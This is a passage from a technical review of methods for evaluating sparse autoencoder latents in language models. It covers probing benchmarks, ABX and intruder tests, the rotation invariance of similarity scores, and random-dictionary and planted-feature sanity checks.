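Even a selective probe can't show that an SAE has found the right latents. Suppose someone replaces an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{z} = M\mathbf{x}$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. For every linear probe on $\mathbf{x}$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$, there is one on $\mathbf{z}$ that gives exactly the same answers:

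$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b = \big(M^{-\top}\mathbf{w}\big)^\top \mathbf{z} + b$$

An unrestricted linear probe therefore can't distinguish a good set of axes from a bad one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that this holds for any linear map that gives different inputs different outputs, including one into a larger space.

Restricting the probe to a single coordinate changes this. In the following example, the first coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$ represents "plural", and the new axes are the sum and difference of the old ones:

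| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | Plural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |

A probe that uses both new coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, can add them to get $2x_1$ and classify all four cases correctly. A probe that uses only one coordinate can also classify all four correctly if that coordinate is $x_1$, but at most three if it is $z_1$ or $z_2$.

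An SAE isn't an invertible matrix, since its ReLU is non-linear and its reconstruction loses some information. A probe on all of its latents can therefore do better or worse than one on the original activations, but we still learn little from the result about any single latent. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few latents, often between one and five. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two SAEs with both kinds of probe. The two SAEs did about equally well with probes on all the latents and with probes on one, two or five, so neither represented the concepts in fewer latents than the other.

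The two kinds of probe can give very different results. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the whole representation predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance. The network therefore carried the information, but no single SAE latent passed the researchers' tests for it.

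### Do latents make better probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help with probing. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B. If latents correspond to concepts the model uses, a probe on a few of them should need fewer training examples than one on the whole activation. They trained a probe on the $k$ latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually with $k$ = 16 or 128.

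The score, AUC, is the chance that a probe rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The researchers asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had ordinary ones. For each dataset, they picked whichever probe did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't improve results overall when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, or tested on altered texts such as translations, SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones and often did worse.

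Some apparent successes came from unfair comparisons. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across a whole text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets, but the ordinary probes used only the last token. When both kinds could use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

If an ordinary probe outperforms SAE latents, that doesn't prove the latents aren't features. The probe uses labels to combine every dimension of the activation, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might give only a small advantage. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary probes detected these features with an average F-score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The features were detectable in the activations, so at least in this case the lower score was due to the SAE.

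A single latent recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This may be a miss of the kind that Tian and colleagues measured, or the model may represent the two phrases separately. A high score for one latent shows that it separates two sets of texts, which may differ in more than the intended concept. One latent identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.782, although it seems to respond to strings of numbers. Another distinguished AI-written from human text (0.82) by firing on punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. The ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut.

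Newer designs haven't changed the overall result much. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat several others at sparse probing in SAEBench, but their advantage nearly disappeared on the 113 datasets. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method that learns more consistent dictionaries across random seeds. With probes limited to one or five latents, it performs about as well as the best SAEs, so a method can learn more consistent dictionaries and still concentrate a concept in a few latents.

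### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods at both detecting concepts and steering with them. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers of Gemma models from published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it. The test set also included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. These are some of the averages:

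| | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

"Difference in means" subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it and uses the result as a direction. The steering score is the same combination of concept, instruction-following and fluency that Wang and colleagues used.

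Using labelled examples to choose an SAE latent raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAE's low original score came from inaccurate descriptions. But even 0.917 is weak evidence about the model, because a classifier that only counts words in the text scored 0.914 without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues included this classifier to exploit regularities in machine-written text. The linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst at steering, so a direction can be useful for detecting a concept without giving much control over it.

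Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrates SAEs. They matched latents with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They used each latent alone as a probe, which predicted a tag if the latent fired on a large enough share of a post's tokens. After filtering out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored close to AxBench's published result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but below prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag well also tended to steer towards it.

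The comparison gives the SAEs an advantage, however. AxBench fixed its concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and it might have been higher on the new ones, as it was for prompting. Their result is good evidence that some latents can both detect a concept and steer towards it, but it doesn't show how often an SAE has such a latent for a concept chosen beforehand.

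## Triplet tests applied to language models and their features

A team at Apple adapted ABX from speech to text partly because it needs no probe, and changing the probe can change which model scores best. A related test scores SAE latents individually. An ABX test for whole SAE codes is also easy to design, but it can't measure whether the SAE has found the right latents.

### Language and meaning in one text model

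*Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* asks how XLM-R, a model trained on text in many languages, represents a sentence's language and its meaning. There is a separate test for each:

| | X | A (right answer) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The weather is nice today. | I need to buy groceries. | Je dois acheter des provisions. |
| Meaning | The weather is nice today. | La météo est bonne aujourd'hui. | Je dois acheter des provisions. |

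In the language test, A and B both mean that the speaker needs groceries, so meaning can't distinguish them. In the meaning test, A and B are both French. In Poli and colleagues' terms, the first test is ON language ACROSS meaning, and the second is ON meaning ACROSS language.

The researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in each sentence and compared the averages by cosine. They tested all 12 layers of the model's base version on 36 languages (630 pairs), with about 100,000 triples for each pair and test. They also tested copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Their scores are accuracies, so 50% is chance and higher is better. As a check, they built triples in which all three sentences shared the tested property, and accuracy was close to 50%, as expected.

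Both scores were above chance throughout training. The language score dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered, while the meaning score rose steadily. In the finished model, the language score was highest in the lower layers, and the meaning score was higher in the upper ones. The two scores were negatively correlated across language pairs (−0.72), so when the model separated two languages more clearly, it tended to be worse at matching sentences with the same meaning across them.

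The design of the tests doesn't force this trade-off. Suppose a sentence's vector were the sum of a language part and a meaning part in perpendicular directions. B would then always be further from X than A is in straight-line distance, because B differs from X in both language and meaning and A differs in only one, so both scores would be 100%. The negative correlation is therefore a finding about XLM-R.

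However, the meaning test is fairly easy. B is a randomly chosen sentence, so a model could often succeed by recognising the topic, or a name or number that stays the same in translation. The published version also doesn't test whether meaning outweighs language, because B is never in the same language as X. If B were "I need to buy groceries", the model would have to place the French sentence about the weather closer to X than B, even though X and B are both in English.

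The researchers compared the scores with the accuracy of probes trained on the same model. The probes were less accurate at labelling parts of speech in languages with a high language score. Using the saved copy of the model with the lowest language score, instead of the final copy, brought part-of-speech accuracy closer to its best value in 29 of the 36 languages. The meaning score didn't predict accuracy on any task, not even judging whether one sentence follows from another. But that task covered only 13 languages, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

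### Finding the odd one out

Researchers usually score the interpretability of SAE latents using written descriptions, so a low score can mean that the latent is incoherent or that its description is poor. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the description and consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell texts on which it fires from texts on which it doesn't, even if they can't put the difference into words.

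In their main test, a judge tries to find the intruder among five texts of 32 tokens each. The latent fires at similar strength on four of them, and the tokens on which it fires are highlighted. The intruder is a text on which other latents fire but this one doesn't, with a similar number of random tokens highlighted. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%.

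Sufficiently capable language models can substitute for the human judges. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, compared with 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27% of the time. The human scores are noisy because each latent had only 10 to 20 trials. A score of 64% from 15 trials has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Their second method is faster and closer to ABX. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, processes a set of texts $E^+$ on which the latent fires and a set $E^-$ on which it doesn't. It also processes a new text $q$ on which the latent fires. If each set has $N$ texts, the score for $q$ is

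$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)\Big)$$

If $q$ has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two texts in $E^+$, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two in $E^-$, then $\Delta_+$ is (1.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0.5. Paulo and Belrose do the reverse for a text on which the latent doesn't fire and combine many of these comparisons into an AUC.

They compared both methods with two scores based on written descriptions. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts whether a text makes the latent fire. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens do. These are the correlations between the scores:

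| | Human intruder test | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding method | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Intruder test with a language model | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | – | 0.64 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.64 | – |
| Embedding method without fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Removing the description makes the procedure simpler, but on the larger sample, fuzzing agrees with the human judges about as well as the methods that need no description. Those methods appeared to have a larger advantage in the preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, which covered 56 latents. In that sample, the intruder test with a language model had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing.

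The embedding method also isn't fully independent of descriptions. It worked poorly until Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the embedding model on latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The fine-tuning latents came from a different language model, so the test latents were new, but the fine-tuning still fitted the embedding model to latents with good descriptions.

In a variant of the intruder test, the latent fired on all five texts but at a different strength on one. If latents were only on or off, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, could only guess which text was different. It found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, so differences in strength are often meaningful. It found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong example seemed to belong because it was the clearest case of what the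 weak ones had in common.

Both methods define categories by whether the latent fires and use an outside judge to assess similarity, whereas in the speech challenges people supplied the categories and the system under test supplied the distances. The methods therefore need no gold labels and can be used on any latent that fires often enough. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model of protein structure, where 61 of 141 latents scored reliably above chance.

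A high score shows that the texts on which a latent fires look alike to the judge, but not that the latent fires on all texts of that kind. A "number" latent that misses dates could still get a perfect score. The intruder is also an arbitrary text rather than one similar to the others, so if a latent fires on past-tense verbs in news reports, the judge can reject a recipe without noticing the verbs.

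### An ABX test for an SAE: an illustration

An ABX test with written sentences would allow closer comparisons. The following hypothetical design would test whether an SAE's latents separate past from present tense.

X and A must be different sentences, because a language model produces identical activations each time it processes the same text. In speech, two recordings of "bag" always differ a little. X and A can differ in their verbs. With the frame fixed as "The nurse … the door", X could be "The nurse opened the door", A "The nurse painted the door" and B "The nurse paints the door". To vary the frame, X stays the same while A and B become "Two boys painted a fence" and "Two boys paint a fence".

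The scorer reads the activation at the full stop because that token is the same in every sentence. If it read the activation at the verb, the test might only detect the spelling "-ed". The scorer then takes the vector of SAE latent strengths for each sentence and compares these vectors by angle. It doesn't need time warping because each sentence has only one vector.

Suppose the SAE has three latents, which respond to the past tense, to nurses and to boys:

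| | Past | Nurse | Boys | Angle from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse opened the door (X) | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| The nurse painted the door | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18° |
| The nurse paints the door | 0 | 2 | 0 | 27° |
| Two boys painted a fence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 72° |
| Two boys paint a fence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 90° |

The cosine of the first angle is (1×2 + 2×2 + 0×0)/(√5 × √8) = 0.949, which gives 18 degrees. With the frame fixed, A is at 18 degrees and B at 27, so the trial succeeds. With A and B both about the boys, A is at 72 degrees and B at 90, so it succeeds again. But if A is about the boys and B is about the nurse, A is at 72 degrees and B at 27. The trial then fails because the nurse affects the angle more than the tense does, even though the "past" latent is correct for every sentence.

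Ties would be common when the frame varies. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that latent strengths are never negative, so the cosine between two codes lies between 0 and 1. Two sentences that share no active latents are exactly 90 degrees apart, so if neither A nor B shares one with X, the trial is a tie and scores half a point.

The raw activations may already separate the tenses, so an accuracy above 50% would not show that the SAE helps. The scorer should therefore run the same triples on the raw activations and on a dictionary of random directions. Random directions are a strong baseline because projecting vectors onto thousands of them roughly preserves the angles between the vectors.

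### A real test of what survives translation

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a real experiment along similar lines, though without triples. It took advantage of the fact that Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and that software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases, and ran them through Google's Gemma 3 27B and its SAEs. If $F$ and $F'$ are the sets of latents that fire at the last token of two texts, their overlap is

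$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

This is 1 if the same latents fire on both texts and 0 if they have none in common. These are the averages over all layers:

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| All three (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
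| All three and the meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both compare English with Russian and differ only in meaning. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 therefore indicates that many latents respond to content. However, as in the meaning test for XLM-R, the unrelated sentence is an easy alternative, so these latents may track only the general topic.

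Karne then checked individual latents whose published descriptions named a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". In a late layer, these latents failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 15% of the Russian originals, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of those in Cyrillic. Karne had selected latents that fired on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which favours English and Russian over Serbian but doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet. The gap between 26% and 35% is therefore better evidence that a latent can depend on a text's form as well as its content, a dependence that an average over all latents would have hidden.

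### Why the angles can't show which latents are right

The ABX score for an SAE has a deeper problem than easy alternatives. As with speech vectors, rotating all the codes together leaves it unchanged. A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For any two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$,

$$(Q\mathbf{u}) \cdot (Q\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u}^\top Q^\top Q\, \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

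Setting $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{u}$ shows that lengths don't change either. The angle depends only on dot products and lengths, so it stays the same, and so does the ABX score.

In the example, rotating the "past" and "nurse" axes by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

| | Tense | (Past + nurse)/√2 | (Nurse − past)/√2 | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse opened the door | past | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0 |
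| The nurse painted the door | past | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse paints the door | present | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Two boys painted a fence | past | 1.41 | −1.41 | 2 |
| Two boys paint a fence | present | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rotation leaves all the angles unchanged, but none of the three numbers now separates the tenses. For example, "The nurse paints the door" and "Two boys painted a fence" have the same value on the first mixture. Both codes get the same ABX score, although only the original code has a latent for the past tense.

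A perfect SAE might not score higher than the raw activations. Suppose its dictionary directions are perpendicular, with length 1, and it rebuilds every activation exactly as $\mathbf{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}$, with no offset. Then the angles between codes equal the angles between activations, by the same calculation as above, so the SAE gets the same ABX score as the raw activations even though it has found all the right features. Real dictionaries have more directions than can be perpendicular, so their scores will differ from the raw ones, but a higher score could just mean that the SAE left out some irrelevant variation.

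Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brains with neural networks. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that the most popular similarity measures ignore rotation, so they can't detect whether individual neurons in two systems respond to the same things.

This limit applies to the score, and the true axes may still be discoverable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that no method can be sure of recovering the independent factors behind a dataset without assumptions about the method and the data. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), this is because a different set of factors that thoroughly mixes the originals can produce the same data with the same probability. SAEs rely on the assumption that features are sparse. If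 two features are each off most of the time, most activations lie along one of two lines, and only axes along those lines give sparse codes. ABX does not use this sparsity, because rotating the axes away from the lines does not change the angles between activations.

### Three repairs and their costs

**Scoring single latents.** A score for the "past" latent alone does change under rotation, but ABX is a poor way to compute it. The latent has a strength of 1 on "The nurse opened the door" (X), 2 on "Two boys painted a fence" (A) and 0 on "The nurse paints the door" (B). X is equally far from A and B, so the trial is a tie, even though a threshold just above 0 separates the tenses. An AUC would avoid this problem because it depends only on whether past sentences have higher values than present ones.

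The larger problem is that someone has to choose the latent. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and each fires at random on half of all sentences. With five past and five present sentences, the chance that a given latent fires on all the past ones and none of the present ones is 1 in 1,024, so about 16 latents would do so by luck. The scorer therefore needs to choose the latent using one set of sentences and test it on another. A single latent will also score badly if the SAE has split the past tense across several latents, such as one for regular verbs and one for irregular verbs.

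Karne's overlap counts only which latents fire, so it also depends on the axes, since rotation changes which entries are zero. It removes the problem of varying strength but discards the information in that strength, which Paulo and Belrose found meaningful. The sentence frame can still dominate. "The nurse opened the door" shares one of three active latents with "Two boys painted a fence" and one of two with "The nurse paints the door", so the triple still fails. The scorer also can't make the comparison with raw activations, because almost every number in them is non-zero.

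**Comparing with rotated copies.** Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared a layer of 256 neurons with a randomly rotated copy. The layer came from AlexNet, an image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wood or the colour red. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its regions of strong activation overlapped enough with the regions marked for that concept. Rotating the layer reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. The rotated layer contained the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation, so the drop shows that the original axes matched human concepts better than the rotated ones did.

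*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, reports that rotation caused a significant drop in both networks tested. But the result depends on how the network is built. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the test on layers without an activation function (a non-linear step, such as ReLU, that acts on each number separately). Rotating these layers caused no drop, and in one network it increased the number of interpretable neurons. Without an activation function, there is less reason for a network's features to line up with its neurons.

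A randomly rotated copy is too weak a baseline for an SAE. The SAE's code is sparse and non-negative, while the rotated code has many non-zero entries, about half of them negative. The SAE could score higher because sparse codes suit single-latent scores, whether or not its latents are the right ones. Another sparse dictionary with different directions would be a fairer comparison. The rotation test also can't replace labels, since Bau and colleagues needed labeled images to count the detectors.

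### Where can the categories come from?

All of these tests except Paulo and Belrose's start from categories that someone chose. Human concepts are the easiest to use, because a researcher can write as many pairs of past-tense and present-tense sentences as the test needs. But, like the phoneme test, a test based on human concepts can't reveal a new category. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron gets a low score if it responds to a concept missing from their labels, even one that people would recognise at once.

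Some concepts may be missing because people have no word for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern that human players had not thought of. A test based on human Go terms would have no category for such a pattern.

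Chess provides better evidence. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new concepts, without using human labels, from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied example positions for these concepts, and all four improved. So people can learn a concept that has no name. The researchers had looked for concepts that could be taught, so their success doesn't indicate how many of AlphaZero's concepts can't be.

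Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that language models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue mathematically that there are more ways to divide up a network's possible states than there are finite descriptions. This is true if there are infinitely many states, but almost all of those divisions are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a model uses any that people can't describe. Their stronger argument is that researchers mostly look for concepts they can already name, so repeatedly finding familiar ones is weak evidence about what else is there.

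Even a familiar name can describe a feature slightly wrongly. Suppose a language model has no feature for the past tense but has one for completed events. It would fire on "The nurse has opened the door", which is not in the past tense, but not on "The nurse believed the story", which is. An SAE that found this feature exactly would lose points on a test of tense, and the scorer might blame the SAE. Hewitt and colleagues recommend giving such features new names to remind researchers that a model's concept of sentiment, for example, probably differs from the human one.

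A scorer could also take its categories from the model's behaviour, without any human concept, by treating two texts as the same if the model predicts the same continuations for both. It would have to compare long continuations, because some distinctions the model represents may barely affect the next token. After "The nurse opened the" and "The nurse opens the", the model may give "door" nearly the same probability, and the difference in tense might not matter until the verb in the next sentence. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) finds that models trained to predict the next token do represent distinctions that matter only later. Categories based on continuations would also mix many features together, since texts usually differ in several ways that affect what comes next.

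Interventions can narrow this down. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats SAE latents as symbols in an unknown, "alien" language and defines their meaning through the model's behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues consider a representation identified once researchers can locate it reliably and change it with stable effects, even if nobody can say what it means. A scorer could remove a latent's contribution from many texts and group the texts by how the output changes. These groups would depend on the latent under test, so the SAE would be evaluated partly against its own output unless a different method supplied the groups.

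Chanin planted known features in an artificial model, which avoids both relying on human concepts and this circularity, but the results may not carry over to a real language model.

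## Random dictionaries and planted features: two checks on the scores

The speech challenges placed every score between a weak baseline and a topline made from gold transcriptions. Papers on SAEs rarely give either, so readers can't tell whether a sparse probing accuracy of 0.72 is closer to what a perfect dictionary would score or to what a meaningless one would. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues looked for both reference points in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They planted known features in artificial activations and counted how many an SAE found. They also built SAEs with random parts for real language models and measured how far the usual scores fell.

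### Good reconstruction, few features

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 features on in a typical sample. The team trained four SAE designs, all with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They compared each feature with the closest latent and checked whether their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

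| Design | Which latents are active | Features found, equally common | Features found, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | The 20 strongest for each input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | The strongest across a batch, 20 per input on average | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, with nested dictionaries | Almost none | 7–9% |

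On the data with unequal feature frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they found almost only the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE can score well on reconstruction without having a latent for most of the other features.

That can't explain the failures on the other data, where all features were equally common. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered from this data, so the other designs failed because of how they work or were trained. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

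They also suspect that TopK's success is an artefact of the simple data, because TopK SAEs with random parts scored nearly as well as trained ones on a real model. But that comparison used the ordinary scores, which don't measure recovery, so it can't show how many real features TopK finds.

### Three dictionaries with random parts

Each latent has one set of weights in the encoder, which determines when it fires, and another in the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues made one or the other random:

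- In the Frozen Decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout. Training still adjusts the encoder, so it can change which texts make a latent fire and how strongly.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random and can turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8). After each training step, the software pulls back any direction that has turned further. The encoder trains freely.
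- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that read the activation stay random. Training adjusts only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs:

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
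|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline does this well on all three measures.

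Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when latents fire, which training can still change in the Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Encoder is therefore a stricter check on these two scores, and it does worse. Its probing score of 0.638 is about 60% of the way from chance (0.5) to the trained SAE's score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

Editing adds latents' directions to the activation, so the decoder matters more. With fully random directions, the editing score was 0.554, not far above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained SAE, but its directions aren't very random, because training can turn each one by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far towards a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine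 of about 0.02. A latent can therefore learn to point largely towards a feature, though not to match it exactly, since Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. When they allowed only 18 degrees of turning, which limits that cosine to about 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681.

Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the results as a whole. Some of the ties are also uninformative, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, which left hardly any gap for a baseline to close.

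Even so, if a dictionary of random directions gets 0.692 on probing, an SAE's 0.721 is weak evidence that it has found the model's features. Size alone may explain much of the random dictionary's score, because with 73,728 latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. One comparison by Ghosh and colleagues also gives reason for caution, because an SAE trained on 5 million activations scored slightly higher on single-latent probing (0.708) than one trained on 500 million (0.684).

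The baselines don't show that the trained latents are wrong, since a correct dictionary and a poor one could get the same score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results on planted features do count against three of the SAE designs, because there they could compare the latents with the right answers. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each score separately.

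### Ordinary SAEs on untrained networks

The opposite check is to leave the SAE alone and randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used several kinds of random network:

- Pythia as it was before any training.
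- A trained Pythia with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread.
- The same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place.

As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that "door" had a different vector each time. They then measured the interpretability of 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing, which tests a written description of each latent on highlighted tokens.

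For the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. That fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated interpretability separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

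A network that has learned nothing can still produce interpretable latents because its input is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ has only a few non-zero entries and the columns of $D$ are directions. If the layer multiplies by a random matrix $W$, the output is

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

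The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are still active. An SAE can then learn a latent for the word "door", which a language model can easily describe. In small experiments, random networks with a non-linear step sometimes made their inputs even easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

They did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. For each latent, they took the share of its total activation that falls on each token in its strongest examples, and calculated the entropy of those shares as in the bitrate formula. A latent that fires only on "door" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy stayed low in random models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers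 represent more abstract properties. High entropy alone doesn't show quality, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

The "door" latent in a random network correctly describes that network's activations, which do distinguish "door" from other words. But a good interpretability score doesn't mean the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture much more in trained models, and claim only that the average score doesn't show it.

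### Sixteen thousand planted features

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses a more elaborate artificial model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is the sum of about 34 features on average. As with words, a few features are very common and many are rare.

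Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature can be on only if its parent is on, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Features with the same parent exclude each other, the way one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child feature's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Weak random correlations link features across the trees.

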